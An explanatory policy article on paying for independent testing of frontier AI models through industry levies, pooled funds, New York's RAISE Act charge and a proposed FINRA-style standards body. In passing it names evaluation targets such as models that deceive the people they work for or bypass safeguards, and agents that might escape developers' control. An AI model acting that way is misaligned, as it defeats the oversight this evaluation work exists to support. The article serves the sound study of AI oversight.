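# Industry levies and pooled funds to pay for independent AI evaluation

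## What a levy-funded evaluation scheme is, and the conflict of interest it answers

A levy-funded evaluation scheme requires the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to pay for independent tests of those models. Each company pays a *levy*, a compulsory charge on the firms in one industry for a stated purpose. The levies go into a *pooled fund*, which combines the firms' payments so that nobody can trace an evaluator's fee to one firm. A *commissioning body* independent of the companies, which may be a regulator or a neutral organisation, spends the fund by choosing the evaluators and setting their tasks.

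Levy-funded evaluation is still a proposal for frontier developers, the firms that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation organisations that are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the AI companies. It lists levies among several possible replacements for this funding but recommends none of them because the evidence is still thin.

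### What an evaluation involves and what it costs

An independent evaluation is a test of a model, or a review of its developer's safety practices, by people outside the developer. Most of this work so far has concerned dangerous abilities and tendencies, such as whether a model can help a user break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people it works for. The simplest method is to give the model a large set of tasks and grade its answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recounts that many early evaluations treated the model as a chatbot and prompted it as an ordinary user would. That method reveals less about a model that works for hours with software tools. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still do harm when other software links its actions into a long chain.

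How much an evaluator can learn depends on how much access the developer gives it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written intermediate reasoning. White-box access gives the evaluator the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training, and the internal signals they produce. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model: training data, source code, internal documents, and versions of the model without the usual safeguards. Most evaluators have only black-box access, often for a few days before a release.

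Evaluation costs money, and its largest need is for people who understand both the models and the hazard being tested. They are scarce. Brundage and colleagues put the whole specialised workforce at a few hundred. They estimate that METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, employs between 21 and 50 people, and that Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, has 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Evaluators also need computing power to run a model many times, and to repeat runs when something goes wrong, which happens often. Faults in the developer's interface may appear only after hours of testing, and an update to the model halfway through can make the earlier results worthless.

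Evaluators that handle unreleased models must also pay to keep them secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, with rules for staff conversations as well as computer systems. Access to an unreleased model has no market price, and only the developer can grant it, so a well-funded evaluator may still be unable to test one.

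### The conflict in direct payment

The developer is the obvious candidate to meet these costs, since it has the money and wants the model assessed before launch. Under direct payment, the developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) name METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, alongside the American and British government institutes. OpenAI has since published some of the confidentiality and publication terms it agrees with such testers. According to a summary on Stan Ventures' website, testers receive either money or subsidised computing, and the payment never depends on whether the findings are favourable.

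A fee that doesn't depend on the results removes the crudest form of bribery but still leaves the evaluator with a reason to please the developer, which is the chance of being hired again. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects a 90 percent chance of another contract after a mild report and a 60 percent chance after a harsh one. This year's fee is the same either way, but the harsh report costs the evaluator 30 percent of $2 million, or $600,000, in expected income next year, and more in the years after. This pressure exists even if the developer makes no threats, as long as it is free to hire another evaluator. Brundage and colleagues also conclude that pay independent of results is necessary but insufficient, because the evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on what it finds.

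The standard example comes from company accounting. Enron, an energy company, was the seventh largest publicly traded corporation in the United States when it declared bankruptcy in December 2001. Its outside auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five big accounting firms. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week. Roughly $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Consulting fees had overtaken audit fees in 1999.

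Some of the consulting concerned the same dealings that Andersen then had to audit. Andersen charged about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, four transactions that Enron used to offset almost $1 billion of investment losses in its accounts. Andersen staff voiced misgivings internally about Enron's bookkeeping while approving the accounts. In March 2001 Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his oversight role on the Enron account at Enron's request. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, described the auditor's position to the Los Angeles Times (2002): "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client."

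Antle added that nobody could yet tell whether the fees had swayed Andersen's judgement, and the Senate figures do not settle the question. Joseph Berardino, the head of Andersen, pointed out that Enron supplied less than 1 percent of the income of a $10 billion firm. That is far below the 10 or 15 percent of fees at which rules on auditor independence often treat a client as a threat. The Bass episode suggests that a firm-wide percentage can mislead, because a client can put pressure on the individual who raises an objection, however small its share of the firm's income.

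If a pooled fund had paid for the audit and nothing else had changed, Andersen would still have had $27 million a year of consulting work to lose. A levy therefore removes the conflict of interest only if the evaluator has no other business with the firm it assesses.

Fear of losing its reputation gave Arthur Andersen a reason to audit Enron honestly throughout their years together, but that incentive was too weak. Enron's fees arrived every week, while damage to the firm's name was remote and uncertain until Enron had already failed. Those who trust auditors to police themselves can point to how much Andersen eventually lost. As The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* relates, the firm gave up its licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over its handling of the Enron audit, and it never recovered its standing, even though the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

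### Five decisions

Money is only one of the ways in which a developer can influence its evaluator. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit systems in fields from nursing homes to organic food and concluded that an outside audit may be no different in practice from a company's review of itself. This happens when the company selects and pays the auditor, fixes the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards. Their survey treats selection and payment as a single feature. For judging a levy it helps to separate them, which gives five decisions:

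- who pays the evaluator;
- who chooses the evaluator;
- who sets the scope, meaning the questions and the systems under test;
- who sees the results;
- who can end the arrangement.

A company can give up one of these and keep the rest. A regulator could pick the evaluator and bill the developer, who would still pay but no longer choose. A developer could also use a pooled fund to hire whichever evaluator it liked. This second arrangement would appear independent but preserve most of the conflict, because the evaluator would still be competing for the developer's favour.

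Audits of automated hiring software have also raised problems over who sets the scope and who controls the results. Raji and colleagues report that outside researchers examined Pymetrics's products in a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped to frame the questions. HireVue, another vendor, controlled the scope of its audit by the consultancy ORCAA and handled the publicity through its own public relations staff. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the audit. Both problems would have remained even if a third party had paid for the audits.

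METR's position shows why the power to end an arrangement should be considered separately from payment. METR is funded by donations and, according to its donation page, cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it had taken no payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. It does take free access to their models for evaluations and research. METR's *Why donate?* notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside the developers might escape control. A developer that disliked such a report could not cut METR's pay, but it could decline to take part in the next one. Brundage and colleagues see an implicit pressure here to avoid findings that might lead to an evaluator losing access,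 and that pressure exists even without a fee.

### One dollar through a levy scheme

Following a single dollar makes it easier to see which of the five decisions a levy moves. First, a law names the firms that must pay and sets a rate on some measurable quantity, called the levy base, which might be revenue, spending on equipment or the computing power used in training. A public agency then collects the dollar with the rest of the developer's bill and pays it into the fund, along with the other developers' money.

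The commissioning body then decides what needs testing. It keeps part of the money for its running costs, selects an evaluator, writes the task and signs the contract. The evaluator spends its share on salaries, computing and security. It gets access to the model from the developer, runs the tests and writes a report, which goes first to the commissioning body.

A levy protects an evaluator's independence mainly by fixing what each developer owes, and less by pooling the money. Suppose an industry has three developers that pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million a year. If an evaluator receives $4 million to test the largest firm's model, half of that sum came from the firm under test. With so few frontier developers, no fund could make each one's share negligible. But the largest firm owes $50 million whichever evaluator does the testing and whatever the report contains, so it has no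 payment to withhold from the evaluator. The $600,000 penalty for harshness in the earlier example therefore disappears, provided that the commissioning body does not itself prefer mild reports. Raji and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them, which is some reason to think that the change matters in practice.

| Decision | Under direct payment | Under a basic levy scheme | Does the levy change it? |
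|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The assessed developer | The pooled fund | Yes |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The commissioning body | Yes |
| Who sets the scope | The developer and evaluator, by contract | The commissioning body, within the access the developer allows | In part |
| Who sees the results | Whoever the contract names | The commissioning body, and others only if the rules provide for it | In part |
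| Who can end the arrangement | The developer, by dropping the evaluator or refusing access | The commissioning body can end the contract; the developer can still refuse access | In part |

The last three rows depend on law unrelated to funding. A commissioning body can ask for a test of a model's internal workings, but if the developer offers only black-box access, the evaluator can run only a black-box test. A statute could pair the levy with duties to admit evaluators and to publish. Without those duties, evaluators would be well funded but would still need the developer's permission.

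### Voluntary money, and money for overseers

Two other arrangements are easily confused with a levy. One is a voluntary fund, in which companies pool their money and an independent body spends it, but no law obliges them to contribute. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund of this kind, the AI Assessment Fund. A voluntary fund can start without legislation, but any contributor can leave. A developer that could no longer drop its evaluator could instead threaten to stop supporting the fund, and a large contributor's threat would alarm every evaluator the fund pays. Developers that stay out also save the expense, which puts more careful firms at a disadvantage. A compulsory levy prevents developers from leaving or staying out, but it requires a law and an agency to enforce it.

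The other arrangement is also compulsory, but the levy pays for a body that licenses and inspects evaluators, while developers still choose and pay the evaluators themselves. The United States did this for company audits after Enron. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which gets most of its budget from a charge on listed companies and brokers, and the audited company still hires and pays its own auditor. An overseer costs far less than the evaluations themselves because it checks only a sample of them. The evaluator still has a $600,000 reason to be lenient but now risks punishment for it, so the result depends on how often the overseer inspects and how severely it acts on what it finds.

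## The case for a compulsory levy and a neutral commissioning body

Supporters of an evaluation levy argue that frontier developers should pay to have the risk examined because they create it. They also argue, on different grounds, that developers should not choose the examiner.

### Why developers should pay

The argument for making developers pay is that evaluation is part of the cost of making a hazardous product. A developer collects the revenue from a new model, while an accident could hurt people who never bought or used it. If taxpayers or donors fund the testing, the developer keeps that revenue without paying the full cost of launching the model safely. Legislators came close to this view in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the bill that gave the state's AI safety law its final form. They wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion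 to the foreseeable risks.

Alternatives to a levy have drawbacks. Koivula and Tlaie, who proposed the AI Assessment Fund, call philanthropic support for evaluators "unpredictable and insufficient". *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) warns that a government could threaten funding cuts to push an evaluation body into decisions against its will. A levy tied to the size of the industry would at least grow with the amount of testing.

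The case for a compulsory levy is that developers benefit from evaluation whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a new method for detecting a dangerous ability costs $6 million to develop and would save each of three developers $3 million in avoided accidents. No developer would pay for it alone, but if all three split the cost, each would pay $2 million and come out $1 million ahead. If one refused to pay and the other two covered the cost, it would still save $3 million, while the other two would pay $3 million each and only break even. A levy of $2 million on each developer prevents this and leaves all three better off, before counting any benefit to the public.

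That reasoning fits research into methods better than a test of one developer's unreleased model. A regulator could simply bill the developer for such a test, but billing for each test gives the developer a financial reason to resist every additional one. Under a levy, the developer owes the same amount however many tests the commissioning body orders that year.

### Why somebody else should choose

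Raji and colleagues concluded that "auditors should ideally not be selected or paid directly by auditees". They drew partly on research into vehicle inspection, which found that car owners favoured lenient inspectors when they could choose, and were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. Standards can fall in such a market even without bribery, because lenient stations gain customers and strict ones lose them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected the same in AI if developers could freely select their evaluators, writing that "this could easily lead to a race to the bottom".

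Lenient testing would be harder to spot in AI than in vehicle emissions. An emissions test compares a reading with a fixed limit, so a second station can repeat it. The search for dangerous behaviour in a new model has no natural end, so an evaluator can please its client by stopping early and still report accurately on everything it tried.

A neutral commissioning body could also divide the work better, even if every evaluator were honest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried that evaluators acting separately would duplicate some tests and neglect others. In their example, half of the evaluation organisations study deception and none study a model's ability to plan over long periods, which would be a poor use of scarce experts. Evaluators may also prefer to study risks where they can show quick progress. A body that sees all the contracts can notice a gap and pay an evaluator to fill it.

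Critics can object that a single commissioning body would concentrate a great deal of judgement in one organisation. If it misunderstood the hazards, it would misdirect the whole industry's testing, whereas several developers hiring evaluators separately might make different mistakes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing that several evaluators be assigned to each frontier model according to their strengths. They doubt that any single organisation could produce a complete set of tests in the present state of the science. Using several evaluators protects against one evaluator's errors, but not against the commissioning body telling all of them to test for the wrong hazards.

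### Proposals for a central fund

Raji and colleagues described an early version of the idea in 2022, thinking more of automated hiring tools and online platforms than of frontier models. They saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or alternatively in paying auditors from a central fund. A full levy scheme would do both. They also favoured an oversight board, inside or outside a public agency, that would monitor auditors and set the expected scope of their work. The board could forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit, such as the consulting that Arthur Andersen could still have sold under a pooled fund alone. Their recommendation does not specify who would pay into the fund or how much.

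In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a consortium of developers, independent evaluators and governments. It could accredit evaluators for particular kinds of risk, assign them to frontier models, and collect a report from each evaluator recommending approval or rejection. The consortium might also hide the evaluators' identities from the developers, so that an evaluator could reject a model without risking future work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted this would work in a field where most people know each other.

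The consortium would also set the price of each kind of evaluation. Fixed prices would stop evaluators from undercutting one another and let the consortium pay enough to attract evaluators to unpopular subjects. Price agreements among competitors can break American antitrust law, which also covers non-profit organisations, so the plan might need an exemption.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the consortium's own funding "unclear" and listed several possibilities:

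- evaluators charge developers fees and pass on part of the money to the consortium as dues or licence fees;
- governments subsidise the consortium, with the risk of political pressure already described;
- members contribute as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory;
- public and private money are combined.

The CERN model is the most useful of these for designing a levy because it separates payment from control. Member states contribute according to their gross domestic product, but each has one vote. Larger contributors have sometimes sought influence in proportion to their payments, but according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they have mostly failed. However, CERN does not inspect its members, and a developer would have much more to gain from influencing an evaluation of its own model than a government has from influencing physics research.

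### The AI Assessment Fund and the AI Safety Fund

Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund, proposed in July 2025, has more specific funding terms. The leading AI companies would each contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05 percent, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Philanthropists could also contribute. They write that "the fund (not individual companies) would select and pay assessors". An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

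Koivula and Tlaie propose an industry pool with a suggested percentage contribution that no law would enforce. Their model is the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boiler owners organised inspection themselves, and they had a strong reason to join, since a faulty boiler was likely to destroy its owner's premises. A frontier developer has less reason to volunteer, because it would share the damage from a misused model with many other people.

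Koivula and Tlaie add safeguards against company influence. The fund would set eligibility rules for assessors and approve their methods. Assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Sanctions are the least convincing part of a voluntary scheme, since a company that resents being assessed may be glad to be expelled. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually provide an incentive by offering lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments. They concede that this will be difficult because AI could cause worldwide damage, whereas motor insurers cover local losses.

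Koivula and Tlaie's plan would build on the AI Safety Fund, an existing voluntary pool of company and philanthropic money. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, could enlarge the fund to provide the first money for assessments. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund at first. Koivula and Tlaie cite this as a precedent for outside management, which they think would ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their resources. The fund is some evidence that rival AI companies will pay into a common pool and let an outsider run it, but paying for assessors they cannot choose, and who may criticise their newest models, is a considerably bigger commitment.

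### Fees through a government fund

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposes compulsory federal examinations of AI developers in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The examinations would cover five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government-accredited private bodies, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), might later take over some of the work.

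ARI describes three phases. In the first, government examiners conduct all the examinations. In the second, the government and an IVO selected by the developer each examine every area of risk. In the third, the developer selects one IVO and the government assigns another. Developers would pay the IVOs' fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pass the money on. ARI doesn't specify a rate or formula for these fees, or a source for the dedicated funding it wants for the government's own examiners.

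The developer's chosen IVO would still depend on the developer for repeat work, even though the fee passed through a government account. ARI relies on the second examiner to discourage leniency. A marked difference between the two assessments would prompt a review, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could then lose its accreditation.

The earlier example of the $2 million contract shows how strong that threat would have to be. The evaluator's expected income from it next year is $1.8 million after a mild report and $1.2 million after a harsh one. If an undeservedly mild report also carries a one-in-three chance of losing accreditation, the $1.8 million falls to $1.2 million and the evaluator gains nothing by being lenient. Detecting one in three such reports is a lot to expect of any regulator. But an IVO with five such clients would risk all five contracts by being lenient with one.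 Its expected income would be $9 million after a mild report and $8.4 million after a harsh one, so a one-in-fifteen chance of losing its accreditation would cancel the gain. ARI also proposes to cap the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from one developer, and this calculation suggests the cap would make the second examiner a more effective check.

ARI doubts that a healthy market in IVOs exists today and says one may never emerge. If it doesn't, the system stays in its first phase, with government examiners and no fees for private evaluation. ARI's blueprint is therefore mainly a plan for public examination, with a partial version of the levy scheme as a possible later addition.

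### New York's charge on developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the nearest thing in law to a levy for evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. To carry it out, the state has created an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers.

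The Act charges only large frontier developers, defined as firms that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, counting their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The department must assess them "in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the Act. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but the large firms will pay for the office that handles those reports. Because the threshold depends on revenue, a well-financed start-up could train an enormous model and owe nothing until its revenue passed $500 million.

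Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share. If a firm pays late, the office can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed, after a hearing. Firms that fail to file face a further penalty of $1,000 a day. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal, which large developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must use by 1 January.

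The section that creates the charge sets no method for calculating each firm's share. DFS could divide the cost equally or in proportion to revenue, with very different results for a specialist AI company and for one owned by a large technology group. Under the Financial Services Law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, DFS has long recovered its operating expenses from the firms it regulates, and the RAISE Act uses similar wording. Its rules for virtual-currency companies provide one possible method. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, each company pays a baseline amount for the cost of examination and a further amount based on its size. DFS collects four estimated payments a year and then corrects the total.

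As a form of cost recovery, the charge should raise only enough to cover the activity it funds, which here is administration. New York DFS acknowledges, however, that the state spends some of its existing assessment revenue on other programmes, such as firefighter training. The Act requires the office to receive and review incident reports, accept confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, publish a list of registered firms, and report each year from 2028. None of these duties involves hiring an evaluator. Developers still choose their own evaluators, but they must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model.

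In keeping with that limited purpose, the state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the Act, which will pay for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian news report *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. A single company at the lower end of Koivula and Tlaie's range would contribute about the same amount to the AI Assessment Fund.

New York does have an independent body to test AI models, but developers do not fund it. In November 2026 Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, where 80 researchers will test AI systems, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Its initial funding is a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state university system, according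 to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. Developers therefore have no fee to withhold from the centre, but they can still withhold access. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it cannot examine a model before release unless the developer agrees.

### How the schemes compare

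None of the schemes described here is a complete evaluation levy, which would combine a compulsory charge, a fixed base and rate, and a neutral body that chooses every evaluator. The AI Assessment Fund has a fixed base and rate and a neutral body that chooses the evaluators, but contributions are voluntary. New York's scheme is compulsory but does not fund evaluation.

| Scheme | Payer | Levy base | Rate | Compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator |
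|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central fund or regulator's choice (Raji and colleagues) | Left open | None given | None given | Left open | A regulator or accreditation body, as an alternative to the fund |
| International consortium (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Developers, governments or both | Undecided; national income under the CERN model | None given | Undecided | The consortium |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | None | None | No | The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first |
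| AI Assessment Fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Leading AI companies, with philanthropic additions | Capital spending on general-purpose AI | 0.05 percent, as an example | No | The fund |
| Federal blueprint (ARI) | Covered developers, for private examinations | None given | None given | Yes | In the last phase, the developer chooses one and the government the other |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Pro rata shares, on an unstated measure | Enough to cover administrative costs | Yes | The developer; the charge buys no evaluations |

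New York could set up the full scheme in fewer steps than a state starting afresh, because it already has a list of payers, an agency that collects the money and a university centre that can run tests. DIGIT and the centre plan to review developers' safety frameworks together. If DIGIT paid the centre for that review, the cost might already count as an expense of administering the Act, because developers have a legal duty to follow their frameworks. Testing unreleased models would almost certainly need new legislation to widen the purpose of the charge and to require developers to give access.

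A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to scrutinise the development of models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Licensing would exclude unqualified auditors, but it would not by itself stop a developer from choosing the most agreeable licensed firm.

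## The case for a standards body funded by the industry it tests

The United States could have one standards body test every frontier model at the industry's expense, instead of letting developers choose among licensed auditors. The best-known plan for this is Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, based his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

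### Hassabis's proposal

The standards body would choose benchmarks and a threshold score, and any model that reached the threshold would count as "frontier-class". Developers would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Examiners would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. They would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

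Thirty days is a ceiling, but it would still be a large improvement for evaluators who now often get a few days.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", any frontier-class model would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever it came from. Hassabis doesn't say when this would happen or who would decide that the tests were ready. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads research at the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for ending the voluntary phase. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards.

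Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry because the body would have to attract "world-class technical talent" and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing. It would compete with the developers for a few hundred specialists. These costs justify a large budget, but not necessarily one funded by industry, since Britain's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff with public money. A better reason for a private body may be that it can set its own salaries, whereas government agencies usually follow civil-service pay scales. Kahn adds that the White House would probably welcome a scheme that costs taxpayers nothing.

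### How FINRA works

A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join FINRA. Members pay yearly fees based on gross revenue and the number of brokers they register, plus a fee based on the securities they sell. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, an essay opposing Hassabis's plan, gives FINRA's 2024 operating revenue as $1.62 billion, including $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from member firms. Fines brought in another $66 million, equal to about 7% of that regulatory revenue. FINRA therefore has little financial reason to punish its members, though it depends on them for funding.

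The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules before they take effect. Fee changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC may then suspend them. A firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal to the SEC. Public governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' interests change and draw the board away from the public's priorities.

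Compulsory membership solves one problem of direct payment, because a brokerage that resents an inspection cannot hire a milder regulator, and FINRA therefore loses no business by being harsh with one firm. Nguyen and colleagues liken companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits a single standards body imperfectly, because a bond issuer could switch to another rating agency.

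Hassabis proposes a standards body that, like FINRA, would be private, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. He told Axios that independent members should form a majority of its board (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He leaves much of the detail open.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees on revenue, brokers and sales, plus fines | Mostly from industry; no fee base or rate |
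| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary at first; later a condition of releasing frontier-class models in the US |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members; no method of appointment |
| Federal overseer | The SEC | Not named |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most changes | Not specified |
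| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once testing is compulsory; no others named |

### From a White House draft to an industry plan

The federal government had already obstructed developers when Hassabis published. In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies called the interventions excessive. A company that had seen a rival suddenly disable its models might find a review of known length attractive.

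Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating the technology industry, preferred it to direct government control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. But the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic favoured other approaches. Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start.

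Three days after the essay appeared, Eastland and Cook reported that the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. It was still unclear how the regulator would raise money, what kinds of assessment the proposal would call for, or what role the SEC would play.

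That effort stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it publicly, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. These details come from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of an American news report.

The Information first reported in September, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to set up a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors and support testing before release. According to 李, the working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic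 plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers are also unknown.

The companies considered Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser, though they had not approached everyone on their list. Appointing her would add expertise to the authority, but would also give the head of an independent evaluator a role in an organisation run by the developers she evaluates.

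SAFA would begin without the federal overseer that Hassabis included in his design. No public report of SAFA's launch had appeared by early December 2026. According to Tam's *United States*, a review of the law in late November, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would require audits or testing before release. On 30 November Amodei again called for legislation, asking Congress to consider mandatory audits and government power to block releases (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

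The White House has a voluntary accord with six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If each company hires its own auditor, the accord will extend the practice of AI companies paying their evaluators directly.

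### Can firms restrain an examiner they pay for?

Tech Trenches objects that funding the body would give developers "a say in how much obstruction the regulator can sustain". Without threatening anyone over a particular report, they could resist a larger budget and leave the examiners with too few people to search a model thoroughly in 30 days. Developers would also influence the tests, because Hassabis wants the body to consult them until it can write its own tests and keep them secret.

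Developers would have far more to gain from lenient tests than from low fees. Tech Trenches cites plans by the four largest cloud-computing companies to invest about $725 billion in 2026, or nearly $2 billion a day. Delaying one model by a month would not waste all that investment, but even a fee of $100 million a year would be trivial beside it. Developers might therefore fund the body generously and still resist strict examination.

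The defence of Hassabis's plan is that a federal overseer could reject rules that favoured the companies funding the body, and that independent board members could outvote the industry on budgets and tests. FINRA has both safeguards, yet its critics still find serious gaps in its enforcement. Andrew Tuch, who teaches law at Washington University, reviewed all of FINRA's disciplinary cases between 2008 and 2013, a period throughout which its rules covered investment bankers. According to Tech Trenches, he found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them for advice on a public merger or a registered securities offering.

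SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found a similar gap in FINRA's use of its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". According to Kahn, FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, while SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it.

In both cases FINRA had a power and made little or no use of it. SEC approval works well for stopping bad rules, but it does much less when FINRA doesn't open an investigation, because there is no decision for the SEC to approve and no sanction for a firm to appeal. An AI standards body could likewise adopt a strict protocol, win federal approval for it, and then end its search for dangerous behaviour too early.

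FINRA's record is weaker evidence that industry money caused the leniency. The SEC can bring its own cases against investment bankers, which may explain some of the gap that Tuch found, and a regulator may need time to start using a new power. Neither count shows what a tax-funded regulator would have done with the same firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has complained that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Low fines are what one would expect if members had softened their regulator, but public agencies also impose fines that large companies can easily absorb. FINRA's failures are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that oversight and an outside majority are enough than for any particular explanation of the leniency.

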